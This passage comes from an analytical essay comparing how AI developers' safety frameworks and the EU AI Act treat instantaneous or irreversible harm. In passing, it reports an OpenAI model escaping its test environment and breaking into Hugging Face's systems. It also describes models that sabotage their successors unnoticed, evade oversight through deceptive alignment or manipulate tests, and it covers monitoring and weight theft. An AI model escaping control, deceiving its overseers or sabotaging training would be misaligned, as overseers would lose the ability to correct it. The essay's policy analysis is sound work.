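If a rival developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an equally dangerous model is available without them. If the rival has published its model's weights, that model will remain available permanently, so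 one company's irreversible act could justify weaker protection at another, within the limits set by OpenAI's conditions.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the safety part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two frameworks define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI warns in the new one that they may do so.

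The newer governance framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. If a model materially contributed to a nerve-agent attack that killed 60 people, or to a ransomware attack that cost $5 billion, the harm would meet the governance framework's threshold but fall well below the one in the Preparedness Framework's footnote.

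The document has no irreversibility or irremediability condition. The closest thing is the phrase "single incident", which, like "instantaneous", favours sudden events. Ten years of fraud against separate households would be hard to describe as one incident, however large the total. But the figures are only examples of what OpenAI includes, so a slow harm isn't necessarily excluded.

When OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" in light of its safeguards. The UN's guidance for business also includes whether a harm can be remedied, but OpenAI's document has no equivalent criterion. Two risks with the same likelihood and number of victims would therefore be treated the same, even if one left the company no way to correct its mistake. OpenAI does say that it considers a model's release and distribution strategy when choosing safeguards,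 which could partly account for whether a mistake can be corrected.

The lower harm figures may change less than they seem to, because OpenAI has not lowered the level of ability that triggers concern. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, it sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds of version 2 almost word for word. For instance, a model still reaches the second tier for weapons when it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat.

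The new document widens the list of risks by adding harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework. The definition includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that "undermine democratic processes". It therefore covers at least one route to entrenchment, although a ruling party that relied on surveillance rather than propaganda would still fall outside it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. The company believes that monitoring after deployment may deal with these risks better than evaluations beforehand.

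That preference makes sense if manipulation is remediable, as when monitors find a network of fake accounts, the company closes it, and voters hear about it before they go to the polls. It makes less sense for a campaign that nobody discovers until the winners have taken office and replaced the election officials. By relying mainly on later detection, OpenAI assumes that manipulation is remediable, which the fifth criterion was supposed to test.

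Loss of control is the other addition, and the category is wider because it has no irremediability condition. OpenAI defines it as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes a model's evasion of its developer's controls. Meta's definition requires that humans cannot feasibly regain control. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode fits OpenAI's definition, since the model evaded its developer's controls, but it wouldn't fit Meta's because OpenAI regained control. Counting recoverable failures is useful, as they give warning of ones that might not be recoverable.

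OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe a model's skill at long tasks and at deception. At the third tier, a model can evade control so well that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" the evasion. One example is a model that expands its resources "against active countermeasures". This is close to an irremediable loss, though the tier's description doesn't use that word. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except those for self-improvement.

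### The announced rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had just found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as evidence of growing risk. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI thinks the framework, which dates mostly from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds. OpenAI added the five criteria later, in 2025.

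The same announcement included a measure relevant to instantaneous harm. OpenAI now runs classifiers on its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they learn by trial and error. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and require about 20% extra computing, Constantin reported. Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. An alert within half an hour could interrupt a long intrusion, but an agent could do lasting damage in less time.

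Who will apply the criteria in future is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI responded that the team remains.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement for the rules the company was applying. In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it offers to vetted customers for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

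OpenAI's practice has since changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public use. In it, OpenAI also says that it trains frontier models without live internet access. But no new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 2 and its fifth criterion still apply. The reported reasons for the rewrite concern models that approach or cross the thresholds, not the choice of categories, so the criterion may survive.

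At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also argued that competition helps keep power from concentrating in a single organisation. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, however, a loss of human control or a concentration of power would count as severe only if it could be measured in deaths, injuries or dollars.

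## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

In June 2025, two months after OpenAI adopted the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a technical report on its members' frameworks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* explains why some AI harms need rules of their own.

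### The Forum's four features

According to the Forum, these frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks that share four features:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds to the danger, and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".
- Severity and scale: the harm could be severe for many people, or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
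- Velocity and irreversibility: the impacts "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

The last of these is looser than OpenAI's criterion. OpenAI requires a slow harm to be "inevitable" because there is no remedy, while the Forum requires only that it be "potentially irreversible", which is true of almost any attack that might kill someone. The Forum is stricter in its introduction, where it writes that the frameworks typically focus on "severe and irreversible" risks. That wording would exclude a ransomware attack that engineers repair within a month. But the Forum presents the features as "a useful means" of analysing new risks and deciding whether to include them, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

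The Forum pairs speed with permanence because, it argues, such risks "typically lack adequate warning signs before manifesting fully", so developers may not have time to react. This is convincing for instantaneous harm but less so for permanent harm, which can give years of warning. If a government extends AI surveillance city by city, for example, its citizens have plenty of notice, but each step makes it harder for them to object. The word "triggered" suggests that the Forum had sudden events in mind, since a slow, permanent change often has no single moment that triggers it.

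A better reason for the pairing is that being able to react afterwards helps little in either case, as the worked example of a model release showed. The Forum relies on something like this reasoning when it says that the potential irreversibility and scale of some harms "necessitate preventative approaches", including in some cases limits on deployment or further development until adequate safeguards are in place.

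This is the option-value argument, but it isn't quantified and omits the downsides of waiting. Elsewhere, the Forum acknowledges that the same biological skills could speed up drug discovery and lower the barriers to weapons, and it leaves the acceptable trade-off to public debate. It doesn't apply the option-value argument to the thresholds. The Forum says that a developer whose model has reached a dangerous level of ability should ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, but it suggests no stricter standard for harm that nobody can undo. It therefore uses irreversibility mainly to justify having frameworks, and only loosely to choose what goes into them.

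The Forum found its members converging on three areas of risk. It applies "irreversible" only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, it describes widespread disruption to essential services, and for autonomous AI behaviour, its concern is that rapid self-improvement could leave less time to deal with other risks. Both concerns are closer to velocity than to irreversibility.

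The Forum adds that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks, while "cultural factors might shape" how people see other AI risks. This agreement makes it easier to apply safety engineering methods, but it also makes political harms less likely to be included, because a government that intends to make itself irremovable is unlikely to acknowledge that as a risk.

### Anthropic and the odds of a later catastrophe

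Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns the automation of research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

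Anthropic uses "irreversible" or "irreversibly" three times, always about misaligned systems:

- In defining the threshold. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, give it access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly see it sabotage their work in a way that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely later on.
- In the standard for the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage.
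- In the evidence for that argument. A developer might show that its models lack the ability to carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage".

In this policy, the irreversible change is an increase in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe in the next twenty years is 2%, and a model that helps to train its successor plants a hidden flaw that raises the chance to 5%. If a reviewer finds the flaw a month later, the company can retrain the successor and the chance falls back to about 2%. If nobody finds it, and each generation of models helps to train the next, the increase may be permanent. Like diffusion, this is a loss of the ability to prevent harm, and Anthropic counts it even though nobody has been hurt yet and perhaps nobody ever will be.

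As the remark in brackets explains, sabotage tends to last only if it escapes notice, because a company can usually repair damage it knows about. But if a model copies its own weights to a server abroad, the company may notice within the hour and still never get them back. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, separates irreversibility from going undetected in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. One of the framework's unacceptable outcomes is that a model causes its successors to be misaligned "in a way that is irreversible or undetected". The "or" means this also covers sabotage that people notice but can't undo, and sabotage that they could undo if they noticed it.

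Still, Anthropic's gloss is useful because it turns an abstract word into something evaluators can test. They can measure how often a model gets a flaw past a code reviewer, but not whether the odds of a catastrophe have permanently risen. The other evidence Anthropic recommends serves the same purpose. It comes from restricting what models can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring what they do internally, and looking for signs that they tend to deceive people.

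The word has more practical effect here than in OpenAI's framework, where irremediability only helps to choose categories. But that effect is mostly limited to recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. For misaligned systems, Anthropic itself plans to publish reports every three to six months on their abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk. It also expects to keep meeting the industry standard, but does not guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

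Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that one company's restraint can backfire. If it paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a version of Sunstein's point that there may be losses on every side. But competitors could make the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would pause.

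Anthropic has partly answered that problem with two conditional promises. It will delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such a case and it has not yet matched them. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could carry out irreversible sabotage but fell short of that threshold would not trigger them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well.

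Anthropic's policy defines its remaining thresholds by scale, skill and speed. The threshold for known weapons covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Such weapons would cause permanent harm by killing people, but these thresholds don't require harm to be permanent.

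A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

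That clarification affects how to read METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The figure alone doesn't settle whether the policy's test is met, because the test also depends on how the overall pace compares with earlier trends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives people more time to notice a harm, though it doesn't make any harm more reversible.

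### Google DeepMind's other vocabulary

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't use the words "irreversible" or "irremediable". Google DeepMind looks for areas in which future models seem most likely to cause "severe" harm, a word it doesn't define with numbers. It traces the main foreseeable paths to that harm and sets a Critical Capability Level at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe".

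One of these lower levels concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A model reaches the level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Unlike Meta, Google doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent, so its process can start earlier. But a model at this level needs only a lighter review, without the safety case that Google requires for a Critical Capability Level.

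Google comes closest to discussing irreversibility when it explains why model weights need protection. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers.

| A model at this level could | Recommended security | Google's reasons that bear on time or remedy |
|---|---|---|
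| Help attackers with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Give enough help with cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could follow a theft |
| Change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | 2+ | The harm has "lower velocity", and social defences are viable |
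| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 | Theft could weaken society's ability to govern AI, with effects that "may have long-lasting consequences" |
| Fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams | 4 | A thief could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, perhaps with no effective defence against them |

Google therefore treats velocity and duration as severity factors that help decide how well it should guard a model, rather than as conditions for including a risk. This has an advantage over OpenAI's approach because a slow harm such as manipulation stays on the list, with a lower level of protection.

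The reason given for manipulation is open to question, however, because slow harm gives society time to respond, but that time doesn't help anyone recover stolen weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole such a model could use it in one election after another, and voters might or might not learn to distrust its messages. Google describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects that the level may change substantially.

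The reasoning on weapons also has a gap, because Google assumes that the people who would gain most from the model would have to steal it themselves. A state's hackers could steal it and then lose control of the copy, or a criminal group could steal it and sell it. People who could never have broken into Google could then use it.

### Stolen weights and published weights

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat the theft of model weights as a route to harm, not a harm in itself. Anthropic recommends that developers show people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". For known weapons, it suggests precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control of software updates. For novel weapons and automated research, it suggests security "roughly in line with" RAND's level 4. Its own plans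 are less specific and include "moonshot" research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

An earlier decision shows what this approach can miss. In May 2025 Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the threats its security standard had to withstand. One reason was that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely than theft to give them one.

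That comparison of likelihoods leaves out what happens afterwards. When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it can patch its system and retrain the classifiers that screen requests, but it can't do either to a stolen copy. So theft may deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests, at least if the thief might pass the weights on. Detection also helps less with theft. Among the controls it planned in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed fake model weights as bait for intruders and temporary access permits that need a colleague's approval. Bait can reveal an intruder before the real weights are stolen, but detecting a theft afterwards can't undo it.

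Google DeepMind says that the "release or unauthorized modification" of weights may allow people to remove a model's safeguards and reach its critical capabilities. This is equally true of weights that Google publishes. Yet Google may set aside its security recommendation at every capability level, including full automation of AI research, if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

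There are reasons to treat publishing weights differently from having them stolen. A company can test a model before publishing its weights, which a thief will not do, and publication benefits other researchers. Google must still find that the remaining risk from an external release is acceptable, and it may consider the chance that someone will disable the safeguards. But it judges an open release by weighing benefits against risks, and does not favour keeping the weights private by default, even though it could reverse that choice later. METR's example has a firmer rule. Its imaginary developer would not publish the weights of a model that significantly helps non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people.

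Developers also differ, though less, in what they compare a new model with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers the extra capability a model provides over currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon looks for "material" help beyond public research and existing tools. Google defines extra harm relative to a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best available in 2023.

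Under a moving baseline, like the one in Meta's uplift studies, each release may look minor even when the total added risk is large. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline shows the total, but the Forum warns that it could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead. Google measures a model against a fixed baseline, then considers what rival models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

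### Lasting concentrations of power

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind names concentration of power as a risk. Anthropic comes closer, because its threshold for automated research covers fields, such as weapons development and robotics, where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Such a disruption may be temporary if rivals catch up within a couple of years, whereas entrenchment means they never can.

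Anthropic's recommendations also include a safeguard against one route to entrenchment. At that threshold, a developer should show that malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This is a serious precaution, because a chief executive who could replace thousands of researchers with obedient AI systems would no longer need the staff's consent. What the safeguard covers depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An entrenched regime might be extremely stable, so to be covered it would probably have to qualify as an existential threat.

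Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks", which it doesn't define, and the danger that AI research capabilities could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". That phrase describes a loss of the means of correction, which is close to entrenchment, but it doesn't specify who would gain. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to prevent insiders from misusing its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

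METR's example includes concentration of power among the risks that a developer should review. The developer always selects four risks for full analysis: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. It chooses any others partly by "velocity, remediability, cascade potential, and asymmetric impact", and publicly explains why it included or excluded each one. A slow but permanent seizure of power would score low on velocity but be very hard to remedy, and METR gives no rule for combining the two factors. A company that followed the example would still have to give a reason for leaving the risk out.

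In a footnote, METR also suggests that letting outsiders use a model's AI research abilities may help limit concentration of power. Keeping those abilities inside one company limits their spread but adds to that company's advantage. Offering them through a monitored service is a possible compromise, because the developer can still withdraw access. Publishing the weights would share the advantage more widely, but no one could reverse it.

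## The EU AI Act

Most of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use, whereas developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do. A company that sells software for screening job applicants has duties under the Act even if the software is much less capable than frontier models. Annex III lists these "high-risk" uses, in areas including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Providers, the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market, must manage the risks, document how each system works and monitor it after sale. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties.

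The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers reversibility when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Irreversibility is also a condition for reporting disruptions of infrastructure. The definition of systemic risk, the part of the Act written with frontier models in mind, does not mention reversibility. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, delaying some duties but not changing the wording of these provisions.

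### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if the use falls within an area already listed and poses at least as great a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights as the uses on the list (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*). In comparing the risks, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it (myctrl.tools, *Article 7.2(i)*). The legislators left the Commission much less room for judgement by adding that if an outcome has "an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights", it "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

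The Act's rule on reversibility also covers harm that isn't physical. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application because of the applicant's surname, the outcome is not easily reversible under the Act, even if the bank corrects the score and grants the loan the same afternoon. This is because the rejection harmed the applicant's right not to suffer discrimination. The same applies when exam-monitoring software wrongly flags a pupil for cheating, even if the school apologises the next day.

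The Commission must consider the technical means of correction, so without the rule a provider could point to an appeal form and claim that every decision its system makes is reversible. But a successful appeal does not undo the months an applicant spent without a loan, just as reinstatement may come too late for the dismissed workers in the UN's guide on business and human rights.

The drawback of this sentence is that the factor hardly distinguishes one use from another. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health and safety or fundamental rights, and no such harm counts as easily reversible. The result is therefore the same for every candidate and every use already on the list. The Commission could still distinguish outcomes that are hard to reverse from those that can't be reversed, but the sentence doesn't require it to. Sunstein warned that a narrow enough description makes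 any act irreversible, and the Act's rule comes close to the same result. The sentence may matter more for deletions, because the Commission considers the same factors before it removes a use from the list. A provider therefore can't argue for removal on the ground that mistakes are easy to fix.

Article 7 has a separate factor for remedy, which is whether EU law already offers effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". A right to compensation therefore carries no weight, whereas the UN guide accepts money as a remedy in some cases.

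The factor has probably had no practical effect yet. The article applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. Any addition to Annex III will fail if the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

Legislators also gave lasting, non-physical harm as a reason for a ban in the European Union's 2026 amendment. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell AI systems meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably do so because they lack adequate safeguards. Legislators cited the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims. They added that the correction they expect after misuse depends on how a provider released its system, and gave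 open-source releases as an example. A provider that can no longer recall a system may therefore have less to do once people misuse it, but it must still build in safeguards beforehand.

### "Serious and irreversible" disruption

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Commission's online copy of the text, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

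- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- there is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- someone infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Among the serious incidents that the Act requires providers to report, only disruption of critical infrastructure has to be irreversible. Suppose an AI system that controls a city's water pumps fails, and half a million people have no running water for four days. Some of them feel unwell, but nobody needs hospital treatment, and engineers restore the whole supply. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, and the Act requires both, so the provider need not report it on that ground. It would have to report the failure if someone had died or a factory's machinery had been wrecked.

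Irreversibility also determines how quickly the provider must report an incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the time limits. The provider must always report immediately, and the table gives the latest date, counted from when the provider learns of the incident.

| Result of the incident | Must it be irreversible? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No separate test | 10 days |
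| Serious harm to health | No, temporary impairment can count | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | No | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | No, but permanence helps to show that the harm is serious | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The Commission's examples of such interests include "the functioning of democratic institutions". A high-risk system that unlawfully interfered with elections in several countries could therefore fall under the shortest deadline, even if every country could rerun its vote.

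Article 73 gives a provider ten days to report a death but only two to report the permanent loss of a substation. In Springlex's copy, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the reporting period must take account of severity, but permanence doesn't explain the difference, because a death is no less permanent than the loss of a substation. The better explanation is that infrastructure serves many people and the same software may be running elsewhere, so an authority that hears within two days may be able to stop the same failure in another region. That reason applies just as strongly when engineers can repair the damage.

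### What the Commission thinks "irreversible" means

The Act does not define "irreversible". In its draft guidance the European Commission lists things to take into account:

- whether someone must rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore;
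- permanent disablement of a critical point, such as a rail junction or power substation, where repair or replacement takes years;
- loss of a satellite that typically takes years to replace.

Only the lost records are irreversible in the strict sense, since a power company can replace a substation and a government can launch another satellite. The Commission is asking how long and difficult recovery would be, much as Sunstein suggested. That is a sensible reading because almost no damage to infrastructure would meet a literal test, but the thresholds vary widely between items. A damaged substation counts only if replacing it would take years, while the wording on rebuilding has no minimum and could cover a small bridge that a crew replaces in a month. Contamination has no minimum either, so it could cover a minor spill that a water company might flush out overnight.

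The Commission's list also shifts the focus from the service to the equipment, whereas the Act requires the disruption of "management or operation" to be irreversible. Under the list, destroying a substation that takes years to replace could count as irreversible even if the grid operator reroutes the power within an hour. A software fault that stopped trains for three months without damaging anything might not count.

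Two days after a failure, engineers often won't know whether they can repair everything. The Commission advises providers who are unsure to submit an initial report. This makes the requirement that a disruption be both serious and irreversible much less strict in practice, because cautious providers will report many disruptions that turn out to be reversible. But the provider of the water-pump system might be confident from the first evening that the supply would return, and could decide not to report the failure.

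The European Commission published the guidance for consultation on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft in August 2026 (*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). Its examples therefore show the Commission's thinking but may change.

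Sources also differ on when the duty to report begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for the high-risk rules. Both positions have a basis in the amended text, which postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but does not postpone Article 73. The duty has formally applied since August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see how a system can legally be high-risk before the classification rules apply.

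### Other laws that catch a repaired outage

The narrow wording matters less where another law already requires a report. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential and important services, organisations must report incidents that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption can be repaired. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission also proposes that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting duties use the AI Act's system only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under their sector's rules.

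The authorities that supervise AI could still miss some serious failures. The company that runs the water supply might report the outage as a cybersecurity matter without knowing that an AI system caused it. If the system's provider learns of both the report and the cause, the European Commission's draft treats the incident as serious under the AI Act only "provided that the disruption is irreversible". If the disruption is reversible, the authorities might never hear of the flaw, though they are the ones who could look for it in other cities.

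The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose approach the Commission tries to follow, uses two tiers of incident, according to a footnote in the draft guidance. Any disruption of critical infrastructure by AI is an "AI incident", and a "serious and irreversible" disruption is a "serious AI incident". A body that collects reports of both can see small failures build up before a large one. The Act requires reports only of serious incidents and has no lower tier to cover an outage that has been repaired.

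### Systemic risk and the missing condition

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

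This definition does not include reversibility. *Recital 110* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) illustrates the term with harms such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, but does not include reversibility either. The Act's general definition of risk combines only the probability and severity of harm, and the Act does not define severity.

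The Act's definition of systemic risk is wider than OpenAI's criteria because it does not exclude slow or repairable harms. The ten years of repairable fraud that failed OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test could therefore be a systemic risk. The ruling party that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to vote out could also qualify, since harm to fundamental rights counts without any estimate of deaths or dollars. However, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A government might be able to do this with a much weaker model, in which case the threat would fall outside the definition even if the result were permanent.

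The definition also does not require developers to give permanent harm more weight. A flaw that spreads through products built on a model meets the value-chain condition whether or not the developer has published the weights, although the developer can fix it for everyone at once only if it has kept them private. The EU's code of practice for these models does include reversibility as one characteristic of systemic risk.

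Article 55 also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The word "irreversible" in Article 3(49) therefore matters for frontier models too, although the draft guidance does not cover this duty and the code has its own measures for incidents.

### Why classification is broad and reporting is narrow

The water-pump failure made people unwell, so its outcome would not count as easily reversible under Article 7, but the disruption would count as reversible under Article 3(49) because the water supply returned.

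The argument for reading reversibility broadly in Article 7 is that the Commission decides before anyone is hurt. If it wrongly leaves a use off the high-risk list, people face the system without the safeguards required of high-risk providers, and some won't find out why they lost a job or a place at school. Wrongly adding a use costs money and delays useful products, but the Commission can later remove it. Reversibility is only one factor, and the Commission must also show that the risk matches those already on the list, so a broad reading can't by itself put a harmless use on the list.

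Reports come after the harm has happened, and the authority has limited attention to give them. The European Commission argues that limiting the reporting duty to serious incidents prevents a flow of reports that call for no action. It makes this argument about fundamental rights, where it proposes to limit reports to large-scale infringements, but the argument applies equally to infrastructure. If every serious but brief outage required a report within two days, officials might have trouble finding the few that mattered, and engineers would be writing reports when they should be restoring the service.

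These are good reasons for a filter, but irreversibility is a poor one for early warning, the purpose the Commission gives first. Whether engineers could repair the damage may depend on whether a spare transformer is nearby, and a flaw in the software is equally dangerous either way. Repaired failures are also the least harmful way to learn about failures that nobody will be able to repair. Legislators could keep the two-day limit for irreversible disruption and give providers fifteen days to report serious disruption that they have repaired. That would require moving the words "and irreversible" from the definition to the rule on deadlines.

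## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, but gives them only a definition and a few examples to work from. The EU's code of practice supplies a procedure. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society organisations and others. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is the one that addresses harm that is hard to undo.

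### What signing does for a provider

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that sign can therefore cite their adherence as evidence, while others must prove compliance by other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signing doesn't give them immunity, because, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

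The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and has to meet the Act's duties in its own way.

The Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers apply to models released after the rules took effect in August 2025 and extend to older models in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC).

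### How a signatory finds its systemic risks

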